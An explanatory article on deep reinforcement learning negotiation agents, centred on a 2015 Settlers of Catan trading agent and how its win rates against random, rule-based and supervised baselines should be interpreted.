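# Deep reinforcement learning agents for negotiation dialogue: what win rates against rule-based and supervised agents show

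## Negotiating agents, their baselines and how they are scored

A negotiation dialogue is an exchange of offers, replies and arguments between parties whose interests partly conflict, such as two people haggling over a used bicycle or four board game players trading cards. A program can learn to negotiate through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out moves, receives a score for how well things went, and shifts towards the moves that scored higher. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traces the use of this approach in negotiation dialogue back to 2005. Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) does the same with a neural network, which can handle far more situations than a program could list one by one.

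Since 2015, several groups have reported that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning beat older kinds of negotiating program. In an early example, *Strategic Dialogue Management via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cuayáhuitl, Keizer and Lemon, 2015) describes an agent that won 53 percent of its games of Settlers of Catan against three opponents that followed hand-written rules. How much such a figure shows depends on the opponents, the definition of success and the number of games played.

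### Why negotiations are hard to score

Negotiation has "no intrinsic verifier" (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *TERMS-Bench*) of the kind that maths has in correct answers and code has in tests. It is easy to check whether two parties reached a deal, but much harder to judge whether the deal was good.

Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 for a bicycle and the seller would accept $70 or more. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale, but each dollar the buyer saves is a dollar the seller loses. A price of $72 is therefore excellent for the buyer and poor for the seller, and no price in the range is the correct answer.

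In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) give each side a private reservation price, the most a buyer will pay or the least a seller will accept, so neither side knows whether the two limits overlap. If the bicycle's seller wanted at least $110, the right outcome would be no sale, and a buyer who closed the deal anyway would have overpaid. An observer who sees only the final price cannot tell whether the limits overlapped.

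An agent's result also depends on the other party. A buyer who gets the bicycle for $75 may have bargained well, or may have met a seller in a hurry. Zhang and colleagues address this by programming the seller themselves, so the evaluator knows its hidden limit, urgency and habits. They can then compute the best expected result against that seller and measure how far an agent falls short of it.

A cheaper and older solution is to have the new agent play against existing ones and count the results. Games suit this well because their rules determine who wins. Settlers of Catan, a board game in which trading is central, "lacks any analytic solution" (Guhe and Lascarides, 2014), so nobody can calculate the best move. *Game Strategies for The Settlers of Catan* therefore tests strategies by simulating games. The results, however, are always relative to the opponents.

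### Four ways to choose a trade

A baseline is an agent that researchers compare a new agent against. Three kinds are common in this field, and a single trade can show how they differ from each other and from a deep RL agent.

In Catan, players collect clay, ore, sheep, wheat and wood cards and spend them on roads, settlements and cities. The first to reach ten points wins. Suppose an agent has two sheep and one wood. A road costs one clay and one wood, so the agent needs one clay to build a road. On its turn to propose a trade, it could offer one sheep for one clay, or make any of more than a dozen other legal offers, some of them clearly bad.

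A **random agent** chooses among the legal offers with equal probability, so it may well give away the one wood card it needs for the road.

A **rule-based agent** follows rules that people wrote. A simple rule might be to identify the card missing for the next building and offer a card that the building does not need, such as one sheep for one clay. A more elaborate example is the planner that Hiraoka, Georgila and colleagues (2015) wrote for a fruit-trading game in *Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Party Trading Dialog*. It lists the hands it could reach, works out sequences of trades leading to each, and picks the sequence with the highest expected value. It treats every proposed trade as having a 50% chance of success. If it needed clay and had sheep to trade, it would propose a direct swap, which it would give a 50% chance, over trading sheep for wheat and then wheat for clay, which it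 would give a 25% chance.

A **supervised agent** imitates recorded human moves. Its designers train it on past games to predict what a person would do in a given position, and it then makes that move. The training does not reward winning. Zhan and colleagues note that supervised learning only aims to mimic average human behaviour, so if people in the records tended to give up too many sheep for clay, the agent will too.

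A **deep RL agent** of the type used in Catan estimates the long-run value of each possible offer and makes the offer with the highest estimate. Suppose its estimates are 0.42 for "one sheep for one clay" and 0.47 for "two sheep for one clay", because the opponents it trained with accepted the second offer more often and the road was worth the extra sheep. It then offers two sheep, though no programmer wrote that rule and the human records may contain no such offer. The estimates depend on the training opponents, so the agent wastes a sheep when it plays against people who would have accepted one.

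The meaning of a win depends on the baseline. An agent that beats random play has learned something, though perhaps not much. An agent that beats a rule-based opponent has outperformed one set of rules, which may be well or poorly designed. Beating a supervised agent is evidence that training on reward improved on imitation, provided the supervised agent had enough training data.

### Learning from reward

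In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the situation as the agent sees it, including its cards, the board and the offer on the table. An *action* is a move the agent can make, such as proposing or rejecting a trade. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after a move, such as the points it gained. The *policy* is the hand-written or learned rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase its total reward.

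What makes this difficult is delay. Swapping a sheep for clay earns no points. It only makes a road possible, which makes a settlement possible, which earns one point. Q-learning, the method behind the 2015 Catan agent, handles the delay by keeping a value for every combination of state and action and correcting it after each move. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the correction, which splits into two steps:

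$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b) - Q(s,a), \qquad Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \eta\,\delta$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the action the agent took in it, and $Q(s,a)$ is the current estimate of the total future reward from that action. The agent then received the immediate reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$, where the best available action $b$ has an estimated value of $\max_{b} Q(s',b)$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each correction. The quantity $\delta$ is the difference between the current estimate and the one implied by the reward and the new state, and $Q_{\text{new}}(s,a)$ is the estimate after the correction.

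In this example, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 1$ and all values start at zero. In each of three games, the agent trades sheep for clay, builds a road and then builds a settlement, which earns one point and ends the game. In the first game, the value of building the settlement becomes 1. The values of the two earlier moves stay at zero because, when the agent made them, the moves that followed still had a value of zero. In the second game, building the road leads to a state with a move worth 1, so the value of building the road becomes $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third game, the trade leads to a state with a move worth 0.9, so the value of the trade becomes $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

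An agent that always took the move with the highest estimated value would never find out whether another was better. During training it therefore makes some moves at random (one in ten in the experiments of Hiraoka and colleagues), but it stops doing so during testing. Catan has far too many positions for a table of values, so deep Q-learning uses a neural network instead. The network takes a description of the state and returns an estimated value for every action, and training adjusts its weights to reduce $\delta^2$.

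The other family of methods, policy gradients, leaves out the table of values and adjusts the policy directly. The network returns a probability for each possible move, and training changes the weights in this direction:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)\, R(\tau)\right]$$

The network's weights are $\theta$, and $J(\theta)$ is the average total reward that an agent with those weights earns. The policy gives action $a_k$ in state $s_k$ the probability $\pi_\theta(a_k \mid s_k)$, where $k$ counts the agent's moves from 1 to $T$. One whole dialogue is $\tau$, and its total reward is $R(\tau)$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many dialogues, and $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The agent holds many dialogues, and training makes the moves in each one more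 likely in proportion to the reward at the end.

Policy-gradient training suits free conversation, where each word is an action and there are too many possible sentences to estimate a value for each. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) used it in *Deal or No Deal?* to train agents that divide a set of objects by chatting. Before each update, they subtracted the running average score from the dialogue's score. If the average is 6 points, a dialogue that scores 8 makes its words more likely, and one that scores 4 makes them less likely. Without the subtraction, even a bad deal would make its words slightly more likely, because scores in that game are never negative.

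### Opponents in training and in testing

Hiraoka and colleagues trained their agent by trial and error over 400,000 dialogues, too many to hold with people. Researchers therefore use a simulated partner, a program that stands in for the other party during training or testing. It may be a random agent or a rule-based one. Lewis and colleagues used a copy of their own supervised agent and kept it fixed, because when they let both sides learn, the two drifted away from human language.

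An agent may learn to exploit the quirks of its training partner. If a simulated seller always gives in after the third refusal, an agent will learn to refuse three times and will score well as long as it faces that seller. Hiraoka and colleagues drew their training and testing partners from the same kinds of simulated trader, so their results cannot show how an agent would do against an unfamiliar kind. Testing that requires a held-out opponent, one the agent did not meet in training. Bergemann and colleagues trained language models against one fixed opponent and then also tested them against opponents they had not met. Held-out scenarios are a weaker check. Lewis and colleagues set aside 252 combinations of objects and values for testing, which shows whether an agent can divide new goods but not whether it can handle a new kind of negotiator.

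Cross-evaluation tests each trained agent against every type of opponent. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues trained one agent against random opponents, one against rule-based opponents and one against supervised opponents, then ran all nine pairings of agent and opponent type. A harsher test is to train an opponent solely to beat the finished agent. The agent's exploitability is how much such an opponent can gain.

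### Win rates, deals and points

The win rate is the share of games that an agent wins against a stated set of opponents. Interpreting it requires knowing the even share, the win rate expected if all players are equally good, which is 50 percent with two players, 25 percent with four and 14.3 percent with seven. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues checked this by having one rule-based Catan agent play 10,000 games against three copies of itself, and it won 25.24 percent of the games.

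People used to two-player games tend to misjudge win rates in four-player games. An agent that wins 40 percent of four-player games wins twice as often as its average opponent, because the other three players share the remaining 60 percent. A win rate also leaves out the margin, so a Catan player who loses with nine points counts the same as one who loses with three.

A price negotiation has no winner, so researchers measure the points agents score and the agreement rate, the share of negotiations that end in a deal. The agreement rate depends on what counts as a deal. In *Deal or No Deal?*, each agent separately reports the terms of the deal, and both score zero if their reports conflict.

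Points come in two versions. The score over all dialogues is the average per negotiation, with a failed negotiation counted as zero. The score over agreed deals is the average over only those negotiations that ended in a deal. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (2024) reports both, and a simple product connects them:

score over all dialogues = agreement rate × score over agreed deals.

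If failed negotiations score zero, an agent that reaches a deal in 90 percent of its negotiations, at 6 points each, averages 5.4 points overall. A tougher agent that reaches a deal in 60 percent, at 8 points each, averages 4.8. The second agent scores higher on agreed deals but lower across all dialogues, so a paper that reports only one of these averages determines which agent appears better.

Real systems show the same split between price and deal rate. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) compares several methods of running a language model as a buyer. With DeepSeek-v3.2, the OG-Narrator method paid an average of 176.3 when it reached a deal, against 286.7 for ReAct. But OG-Narrator closed only 12.2 percent of its negotiations while ReAct closed all of them, and OG-Narrator's profit was 6.3, against 14.4 for ReAct. With Sonnet 4.5, OG-Narrator closed 67.1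 percent and made a profit of 40.6, against 6.1 for ReAct. So neither price nor deal rate alone shows which method is better. A high deal rate can even be a fault, since walking away is sometimes the sensible choice, as with the $110 seller. Zhang and colleagues count agreements separately for cases where a worthwhile deal exists and cases where none does.

### How much of a win rate is luck

Catan has dice, and many agents make some of their choices at random, so an agent that played the same opponents again would not win exactly the same number of games. The usual gauge of this wobble is the standard error of the win rate,

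$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where $p$ is the win rate, written as a fraction, and $n$ is the number of games.

If an agent wins 300 of 1,000 four-player games, its win rate is 0.30, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.30 \times 0.70 / 1000} = \sqrt{0.00021} \approx 0.0145$, or about 1.45 percentage points. The true win rate lies within two standard errors of the measured one about 95 times in 100, here roughly between 27 and 33 percent. Four equally good players would each win 25 percent of games, which is outside that range, so this agent is very probably better than its opponents. If it had won 30 of 100 games instead, the standard error would be 4.6 points and the range about 21 to 39 percent, so an agent no better than its opponents could easily have done as well. Playing four times as many games halves the standard error.

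*Seeding for Success* (2025), a paper on tabletop games, shows that the formula stays valid even if some starting positions are luckier than others. The chance of winning can change from game to game, as long as the games are independent and nearly all end in a win or a loss.

The standard error measures only the luck in the games that one finished agent played. It does not include variation between training runs, and a second run of the same method from a different random start can produce an agent of quite different strength. In *Territory Paint Wars* (2026), ten runs of one method in a competitive game, identical except for the random start, produced agents with win rates from 55.7 to 93.9 percent. The two weakest were still improving when they were measured, so some of the spread came from slow learning, but anyone who had trained only one agent could not have known which of the ten it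 resembled.

Variation between training runs can exceed sampling error outside games too. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a test of language models on 1,000 questions had a sampling error of about 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice that. Playing ten thousand more games with the invented agent would determine its win rate to within about half a percentage point. To find out whether the training method reliably produces good negotiators, a researcher has to train several agents and report how much their win rates vary.

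## Settlers of Catan against other programs: the 2015 result

The 53 percent win rate comes from a short paper that Cuayáhuitl and colleagues presented at a workshop in Montreal in December 2015. They described their work as the first application of deep RL to agents that converse strategically. A neural network made the trading decisions for one of the four players, and existing programs played the other three.

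### The game and the software

Four players settle an island of 19 hexagonal tiles. Each tile except the desert yields one of five resources and carries a number. Everyone starts with two settlements and two roads. Each turn starts with a roll of two dice, and every player with a settlement or city beside a tile of that number collects its resource. When someone rolls a seven, players holding more than seven cards discard half of them, and the player who rolled moves a robber and steals a card from someone with a building next to it. The other players cannot see which cards were lost, so no player knows exactly what the others hold.

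A player short of clay can get a clay card from the bank for four cards of another kind, or from a port for two or three. Trading with another player usually takes fewer cards. Dobre and Lascarides (2015) examined human games in *Online learning and mining human play in complex games*, and most trades between players in those games were one card for one. So everyone has a reason to bargain, although every trade also helps a rival.

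The games ran in JSettlers, an open-source version of Catan in which people and programs can play each other. Robert S. Thomas wrote the original for a dissertation on AI, according to SourceForge's *JSettlers2* page. After each roll, a JSettlers program works out where it could build, estimates how long it would need to collect the cards for each piece, and chooses a plan. It then looks for trades that would speed up the plan. In the 2015 study, all four players kept this planner, but Cuayáhuitl and colleagues replaced the way trades were chosen to offer and the way replies to other players' offers were chosen.

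The comparison holds building and planning fixed, so a large gap in win rates has to come from trading. This control matters because the rest of the game strongly affects who wins. In one experiment by Guhe and Lascarides, a JSettlers agent with its original rule for placing the first settlements won 15.2 percent of games against three agents that had a better placement rule and were otherwise identical.

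The 2015 result is limited to a trading module inside a hand-written Catan player. *Deep Catan*, a later paper on the same game, describes the 2015 work as covering only a subset of the game's actions. Its own agent, by contrast, chooses its moves with neural networks and tree search and turns down every trade with other players.

### Inputs, moves and rewards

The agent negotiates in codes instead of English. For example, S4C offers sheep for clay. Each offer goes to all three opponents at once and gives one or two cards in exchange for one. The 70 possible offers consist of 20 that trade one card for one, 20 that trade two matching cards for one, and 30 that trade two different cards for one. The agent can accept or reject an opponent's offer, or make a counteroffer.

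The agent can make only offers that it has the cards for. A hand of two sheep and one wood permits 15 of the 70 offers. The researchers added this restriction to speed up learning and to keep the agent to legal moves.

The agent represents the game as 160 numbers. Five count its own cards, 19 give the resource on each tile, 54 mark the buildings on corners, 80 mark the roads along edges, and two give the type of tile under the robber and the turn number. This input leaves out the opponents' scores and cards and the dice numbers on the tiles, all of which a human trader would want. A human trader would also want to know which opponent owns each building, but the input only separates the agent's buildings from opponents' buildings.

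The strangest gap is that none of the 160 inputs describes the offer under consideration. If the published list is complete, the agent accepts or rejects based on the board and its own hand, without information on what the other player wants or would give. It could still learn in which situations accepting tends to help, but not how to tell a good offer from a bad one.

The lack of information about opponents may have mattered less. In *Effects of Belief and Memory on Strategic Negotiation*, Guhe, Lascarides and colleagues (2013) let a JSettlers agent see its opponents' cards and building plans. The agent still won only 24.3 percent of its games, no more than an even share. However, in *Learning Better Trading Dialogue Policies by Inferring Opponent Preferences*, Efstathiou and Lemon found that a learned trading agent had more successful dialogues once it estimated its opponent's hidden goals.

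The network is small, with 160 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 units each, and 73 outputs. It has about 14,300 adjustable weights.

Points in the game supplied the reward, and winning earned nothing extra. After each decision the agent received

$$r = \begin{cases} w_g \times \text{points just gained} & \text{if it gained any} \\ w_t \times \text{total points so far} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

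The weight $w_g$ is 1 for replies and 0.1 for offers, while $w_t$ is 0.1 for both. An agent with five points receives 1 if it replies to an offer and gains a point, and 0.5 if it gains nothing. If it makes an offer, it receives 0.1 for gaining a point, less than the 0.5 it receives for gaining nothing.

A sixth point raises the later rewards from 0.5 to 0.6 per decision, but the researchers set the discount factor to 0.7, so later rewards fade quickly. If the score then stays the same, the later rewards add up to $0.6 \times 0.7 / (1 - 0.7) = 1.4$ with the extra point and about 1.17 without it. The total for a reply is therefore 2.4 if it brings a point and 1.67 if it doesn't. For an offer, the totals are 1.5 and 1.67. Taken literally, the formula gave the network a clear incentive to choose replies that lead to points and, if anything, a slight incentive to avoid offers that do. Cuayáhuitl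 and colleagues described replies as higher-level actions and offers as lower-level ones, and left a comparison of different reward functions for future work.

Each agent trained on 500,000 decisions, or about 2,000 games. It stored up to 30,000 past decisions with their outcomes and drew 64 at random for each update, a technique called experience replay. Because successive moments in a game are similar, random draws keep the network from learning too much from the most recent ones. A second copy of the network, updated only at intervals, supplied the target values so that they did not shift with every correction. The share of random moves fell to 5 percent over training.

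The team trained its three agents this way, each against three opponents of a single type.

### The three baselines

The random trader picks both its offers and its replies at random.

The rule-based trader compares how long it would have to wait to build something with and without a trade. Suppose it is trying to build a road, has the wood but no clay, and expects to need four turns to get clay from the dice or the bank. If an opponent offers clay for a sheep, the trade removes the wait, so the trader accepts. If an opponent offers ore for a sheep, the wait is still four turns, so the trader makes a counteroffer if there is a useful trade it has not already proposed, and otherwise rejects. It chooses its own offers by the same comparison, as Guhe, Lascarides and colleagues describe. They also showed that the rules help, since an agent that traded only with the bank and the ports won 12.7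 percent of its games against three agents that followed them.

Cuayáhuitl and colleagues used an improved version of the JSettlers player as their baseline. Guhe and Lascarides had found that the planner overrated development cards, which players buy from a shuffled deck, once it compared all building options by waiting time alone. They made the program act as if such a card took six times as long to get, and this version won 43 percent of its games against three of the original JSettlers agents. The 2015 baseline has the same setting. STAC (Strategic Conversation), the project that funded both teams, released code that labels these settings the best parameters for the rule-based agent.

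That improvement was in building, though, and all four players in the 2015 games apparently shared it. Guhe and Lascarides did not change the rules for choosing trades. So the deep RL agent faced a stronger Catan player, but the games tested only trading, which had not been improved.

The supervised trader learned to make offers from human games, but its replies follow the same rules as the rule-based trader's. Its offers come from a random forest, which combines the predictions of 100 decision trees. The researchers trained the forest on 32 games among 56 human players. It predicts which resource a person would give up in exchange, given the resource the agent wants, the cards the agent holds and the buildings so far. On games kept out of its training, it was right 65.7 percent of the time.

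The deep RL agent learned both halves of the task, which gives it an advantage over the supervised trader that does not come from learning from reward. It also trained on about 2,000 games, compared with 32 for the supervised trader. Those 32 games contained 2,512 negotiation turns (Keizer, Guhe and colleagues, 2017, *Evaluating Persuasion Strategies and Deep Reinforcement Learning methods for Negotiation Dialogue agents*).

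The supervised trader in the deep RL study learned from hand-labelled games, and a better one may already have existed. A month before the workshop, the same team presented *Learning trading negotiations using manually and automatically labelled data* (2015), in which a supervised trader that learned from automatically labelled human games predicted human trades better, and won more games, than one that learned from hand-labelled games.

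### Fifteen pairings

In each test, a single agent played 10,000 games against three copies of another type of agent. The table shows the percentage of games the single agent won.

| Single agent | Against 3 random | Against 3 rule-based | Against 3 supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not run | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Rule-based | 98.46 | 25.24 | not run |
| Supervised | 97.30 | 27.36 | not run |
| Deep RL, trained against random | 98.31 | 49.49 | 39.64 |
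| Deep RL, trained against rule-based | 98.23 | 53.36 | 41.97 |
| Deep RL, trained against supervised | 98.52 | 50.29 | 41.58 |

The middle column gives the win rates. A rule-based agent playing against three others of its kind won about a quarter of its games. Making human-like offers raised that by about two percentage points, a small gain but more than chance would explain over 10,000 games. The best deep RL agent won 53.36 percent, more than three times as often as any one of its opponents, which won about 15.5 percent each. It also averaged 8.22 points per game, compared with 6.46 for a rule-based agent in the same seat, so its wins did not come from a few lucky finishes in otherwise ordinary games.

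Win rates against random opponents are of little use for comparing the agents, because every agent that does not trade at random wins about 98 percent of those games, whether it follows hand-written rules, imitates people or learned from reward. The random trader won one game in 10,000 against the rule-based agents. In the 2013 simulations, the agent that refused to trade with other players won far more often, so trading at random is apparently much worse than not trading with them.

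Random opponents were useful for training, however. The agent that had trained only against random traders won 49.49 percent of its games against three rule-based ones. This is the most persuasive result in the table because the agent had never played against rule-based traders, so it cannot have learned a trick that works only against the quirks of the JSettlers trading rules. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues concluded that training may not need skilled opponents, which would save the effort of writing rules or labelling human games.

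The supervised opponents reply to offers by the same rules as the rule-based traders, so an agent trained against rule-based traders had already encountered half of their behaviour. The cross-evaluation therefore has three types of opponent but only two ways of replying to an offer, by rule or at random.

The researchers also concluded that an agent does best when it trains against the type of opponent it will later meet. They cited the results against rule-based opponents, where the agent trained on rule-based traders won 53.36 percent of games and the one trained on supervised traders won 50.29 percent. The pattern holds only for rule-based opponents. Against supervised opponents, the agent trained on them won 41.58 percent and the agent trained on rule-based traders won 41.97 percent, which is effectively a tie. Against random opponents, the agent trained on them came second of three,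 again by a margin that could be due to chance.

The supervised traders were harder to beat for all three deep RL agents, which Cuayáhuitl and colleagues attributed to the supervised trader being the strongest baseline. It is only slightly stronger than the rule-based trader, though, and a rough calculation suggests that this cannot be the whole explanation. The calculation assumes that each type of agent has one fixed strength, with the rule-based trader's set at 1, and that a player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of the four players. The supervised trader's 27.36 percent win rate then implies a strength of about 1.13, since $1.13 / (1.13 + 3) = 0.274$, and the best deep RL agent's 53.36 percent implies about 3.43. Against three supervised traders, that agent should win $3.43 / (3.43 + 3 \times 1.13)$, or about 50 percent, but it won 42 percent. The agent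 with random training had a similar shortfall, winning 40 percent against a predicted 46.

The deep RL agents therefore won less often against the supervised traders than those traders' own results would suggest. Three supervised traders at one table may trade with each other and shut the fourth player out, or their offers may suit the deep RL agent less well. The published figures are not enough to tell which. They do show that an agent's strength measured against one type of opponent poorly predicts its results against another, even when the two types share half their behaviour.

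Cuayáhuitl and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, these were the highest win rates yet reported for Settlers of Catan. The comparison means little because the earlier figures come from games against different opponents. Guhe and Lascarides, for example, reached 43 percent by improving how their agent built, in games against the original JSettlers player. The table does support the broader, moderate conclusion of Cuayáhuitl and colleagues that deep RL is a "promising framework" for training strategic agents.

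### Where the extra wins came from

The study also recorded how often each agent traded. The figures below are per-game averages for one agent against three rule-based traders, rounded to whole numbers. The last column is total offers minus successful offers.

| Single agent | Offers made | Successful offers | Total trades | Trades from accepting others' offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 150 | 140 | 282 | 142 |
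| Supervised | 145 | 135 | 270 | 135 |
| Deep RL, trained against random | 145 | 137 | 354 | 217 |
| Deep RL, trained against rule-based | 147 | 139 | 343 | 204 |
| Deep RL, trained against supervised | 151 | 143 | 348 | 205 |

The subtraction assumes that every trade starts with the agent's own offer or someone else's, which is how Guhe, Lascarides and colleagues counted trades in their 2013 simulations. The first row fits that definition, because when all four players are alike, each should accept about as many offers as the others accept from it, and the two figures are 142 and 140.

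The deep RL agents made about as many offers as the baselines, and about as many succeeded, but the deep RL agents accepted more offers. The best agent accepted 204 per game, 44 percent more than the rule-based trader. The paper also reports that its agents "accept more offered trading negotiations", and suggests that knowing when to accept, reject or counter is crucial for winning.

Accepting more trades would plausibly help a trader by letting it collect cards for the piece after the one it is currently planning to build. The rule-based trader turns such cards down because it accepts a trade only when it shortens the wait for the current piece. Accepting more may also hurt rivals. In games among rule-based traders, about 94 percent of offers find a taker, so a player who accepts more readily probably takes some trades that would have gone to somebody else.

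The reward formula also supports this reading, since it gave the network a much clearer signal about replies than about offers. If the network had no input for the terms of an offer, it may have learned something fairly crude, such as when to accept almost any trade. That would be interesting evidence that the JSettlers rules reject too many trades, but weaker evidence about learning to negotiate.

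Making more trades does not by itself win games. In one of the 2013 simulations, an agent that chose its building plans at random made more trades than its opponents but won 2.2 percent of its games. Trades have to serve a sensible plan, which the JSettlers planner provided for all players in the 2015 study.

Agents traded far more in the 2015 games than in the 2013 simulations, which ran on the same software. In 2013 a JSettlers agent made about 14 offers and completed about 8 trades per game. In 2015 a rule-based agent made 150 offers and completed 282 trades per game, more than four per turn. Cuayáhuitl and colleagues do not explain the difference. In the seven games that Guhe and colleagues analysed, human beginners completed about five trades each, and only 12 percent of their offers succeeded.

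This affects the size of the result, because a better trader can gain more when players trade more. In *The Effectiveness of Persuasion in The Settlers of Catan*, Guhe and Lascarides (2014) had tested how much trading alone could help a player win. They gave one agent powers that no real negotiator has: it could force an opponent to accept a trade and get two opponents to stop trading with the third. Its win rate peaked a little above 38 percent, and they attributed its losses to chance and to the fact that any player can trade with the bank.

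The deep RL agents won well over 38 percent of their games without any such powers. The trade counts suggest that at least part of the gap comes from more frequent trading, rather than from possibilities that learning found and the earlier work missed. Even the agent with forced trades never exceeded about 35 trades a game, so trading skill could matter much more in the 2015 games. The 53 percent win rate comes from games in which programs swap cards almost constantly and seldom fail to find a taker. Keizer and colleagues examined in 2017 whether the advantage carries over to games with people, who refuse most offers.

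### Comparisons the study left out

The study's six types of agent (random, rule-based, supervised and three trained by deep RL) could form 36 pairings of one agent against three of a single type. The researchers ran 15. Some of the others would have added no information. For example, a supervised trader playing against three copies of itself would win about a quarter of the games by symmetry, as the rule-based trader did.

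The deep RL agent won 42 percent of its games against three supervised traders. The only comparison for this figure is 25 percent, an even share among four players. A test of one rule-based trader against the same three opponents would have been more useful, because it would have shown how often an ordinary player wins against them.

The larger omission is that no deep RL agent ever appears among the three opponents, so every deep RL result comes from a single such agent playing against older programs. If the deep RL agent is simply better, a rule-based trader should do badly against three of them. But its advantage might depend on being the only one at the table. An agent that accepts 200 offers a game also helps the players who made them, so three such agents might benefit a fourth player that trades more selectively.

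That kind of reversal is plausible, because something similar happened in JSettlers a year earlier. Guhe and Lascarides tested a "smart" planner, which looks ahead to the end of the game, against a simpler one that ranks building plans by waiting time. One smart agent playing three simple ones won only 19.6 percent of games, below an even share of 25 percent. With three smart agents and one simple agent, or two of each, the win rates no longer differed significantly from an even share, so testing only the first arrangement would have overstated the simple planner's advantage.

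One deep RL agent against three copies of itself would also win an even share. The useful results would be in the other columns, such as how long the games last, how many trades take place, and whether the agents still accept offers so freely when everyone does. Playing the three deep RL agents against each other would have shown which training partner produces the strongest trader. The results against weaker opponents show this only indirectly.

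In all 15 pairings, the three opponents were identical to one another. More recent work mixes agent types. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) reports a tournament in a simulated market that placed language-model negotiators alongside three different rivals: the tournament's weakest type, its strongest hand-designed type and its strongest learned type. The other side of the market had four types of agent.

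The supervised trader (27 percent) and the deep RL agent (53 percent) differ in two ways. The supervised trader imitates people, while the deep RL agent learns from reward. The supervised trader also follows the rules when it replies, whereas the deep RL agent has learned its replies. Much of the gap in win rate could come from the second difference, since the agents' visible behaviour differs mostly in their replies.

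A supervised trader with learned replies would separate the two explanations. The data to train one existed, since the human games were annotated for acceptances, rejections and counteroffers as well as offers. Two more agents would have helped, one with learned offers and rule-based replies and one with rule-based offers and learned replies. If the agent with rule-based offers also won about half its games, the network's 70 offers would have contributed almost nothing.

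The study includes one training run for each type of training opponent, so it does not directly measure how much results vary between runs.

Each of the three deep RL agents was trained only once, but together they partly make up for this. They are separate networks with the same design, and they won 49, 50 and 53 percent of games against rule-based traders. Three good results are decent evidence that the method reliably beats the JSettlers trading rules by a wide margin, at least under these conditions. With one run each, the differences among the agents could reflect the choice of training opponent or just the random starting weights.

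## Other learned traders in Catan and in a fruit-trading game

Other traders that learned from reward did much worse in Catan than the 2015 agent, which had a 53 percent win rate. Oliver Lemon, who helped design that agent, worked with Ioannis Efstathiou on agents that learned in a small two-player trading game before playing the full game. One of these agents nearly doubled its success rate in the small game but won only an even share of the full games.

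### Better at trading, no better at winning

In the small game, the learner has seven trading moves to collect the cards for a city, which costs three ore and two wheat. On each move it can offer one card for one, one card for two, or pass. The other player, which Efstathiou and Lemon call the adversary, accepts or rejects. A random goal determines which cards the adversary wants. The adversary never runs out of cards, so the learner only has to discover which trades it will accept.

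Efstathiou and Lemon trained three versions of the learner for 250,000 games each. The version that kept no record of the adversary's replies reached its goal in 28.1 percent of test games. A version that recorded which cards the adversary had accepted did so in 44.2 percent, and one that also recorded the rejected cards did so in 52.5 percent. A likely reason is that a rejection leaves the learner's hand unchanged. Without a record, the learner is in the same state as before, so a fixed policy repeats the offer and wastes another of its seven moves.

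The learner needed much more training to benefit from a more detailed record, which covered 20 comparisons between pairs of resources, such as whether the adversary preferred sheep to ore. With this record, it succeeded 36.1 percent of the time after 250,000 games and needed 5 million games to reach 52.4 percent.

Efstathiou and Lemon then put the 52.5 percent policy into a rule-based JSettlers player. The policy chose the offers, while the player's own rules handled building and replies. In 50,000 games against three unmodified players, it won 25.19 percent, and its opponents won 24.96, 25.24 and 24.61 percent. The standard error is about 0.2 points, so its result is consistent with an even 25 percent share. Efstathiou and Lemon fairly counted this as a success because the learned offers had matched expert rules without training against them. However, despite its large gain in the small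 game, the policy had no advantage over those rules.

One plausible explanation is that a rejected offer does a lot of harm in a seven-move game and almost none in JSettlers. The 2013 simulations by Guhe and colleagues support this. An agent that could see its opponents' cards made about 7.5 offers per game, roughly half as many as its opponents. An agent that knew nothing about their cards and assumed they held every card made 27. Both agents had 3.7 offers accepted per game and won about a quarter of their games. A different uninformed agent won 24.1 percent of its games when it could offer freely, but only 20.3 percent when the researchers blocked about a third of its offers. Knowing what other players want mostly helps an agent avoid failed offers, which do little harm when a program can make as many offers as it likes.

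The record may also have been less useful with three opponents. The policy treated them as a single adversary, so if one player rejected wheat and another wanted it, the record mixed the two. Opponents' needs also change as they build, whereas the small game ended after a few moves.

### A simpler policy that won more

In *Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Negotiation Policies*, Efstathiou and Lemon tested a simpler trader in the same year. It kept no record of preferences and trained against an adversary that accepted every offer, so it only had to learn the shortest route to the cards it needed. It collected the cards for a city in 96.8 percent of its games. They trained separate policies for roads, settlements, cities and development cards, and a JSettlers player used all four to make its offers.

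This trader won 32.66 percent of 10,000 games against three rule-based players, which won 22 to 23 percent each. An adversary that accepts everything may have resembled these opponents, though it seems a poor training opponent for a negotiator. In the 2015 study, about 94 percent of the rule-based traders' offers were accepted. If these games were similar, a trader gained most from knowing which cards to ask for.

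It did even better against three supervised traders that imitated human offers, winning 36.32 percent of games. The deep RL agents had shown the opposite pattern, winning less often against supervised traders than against rule-based ones, so which kind of opponent is harder depends on the agent.

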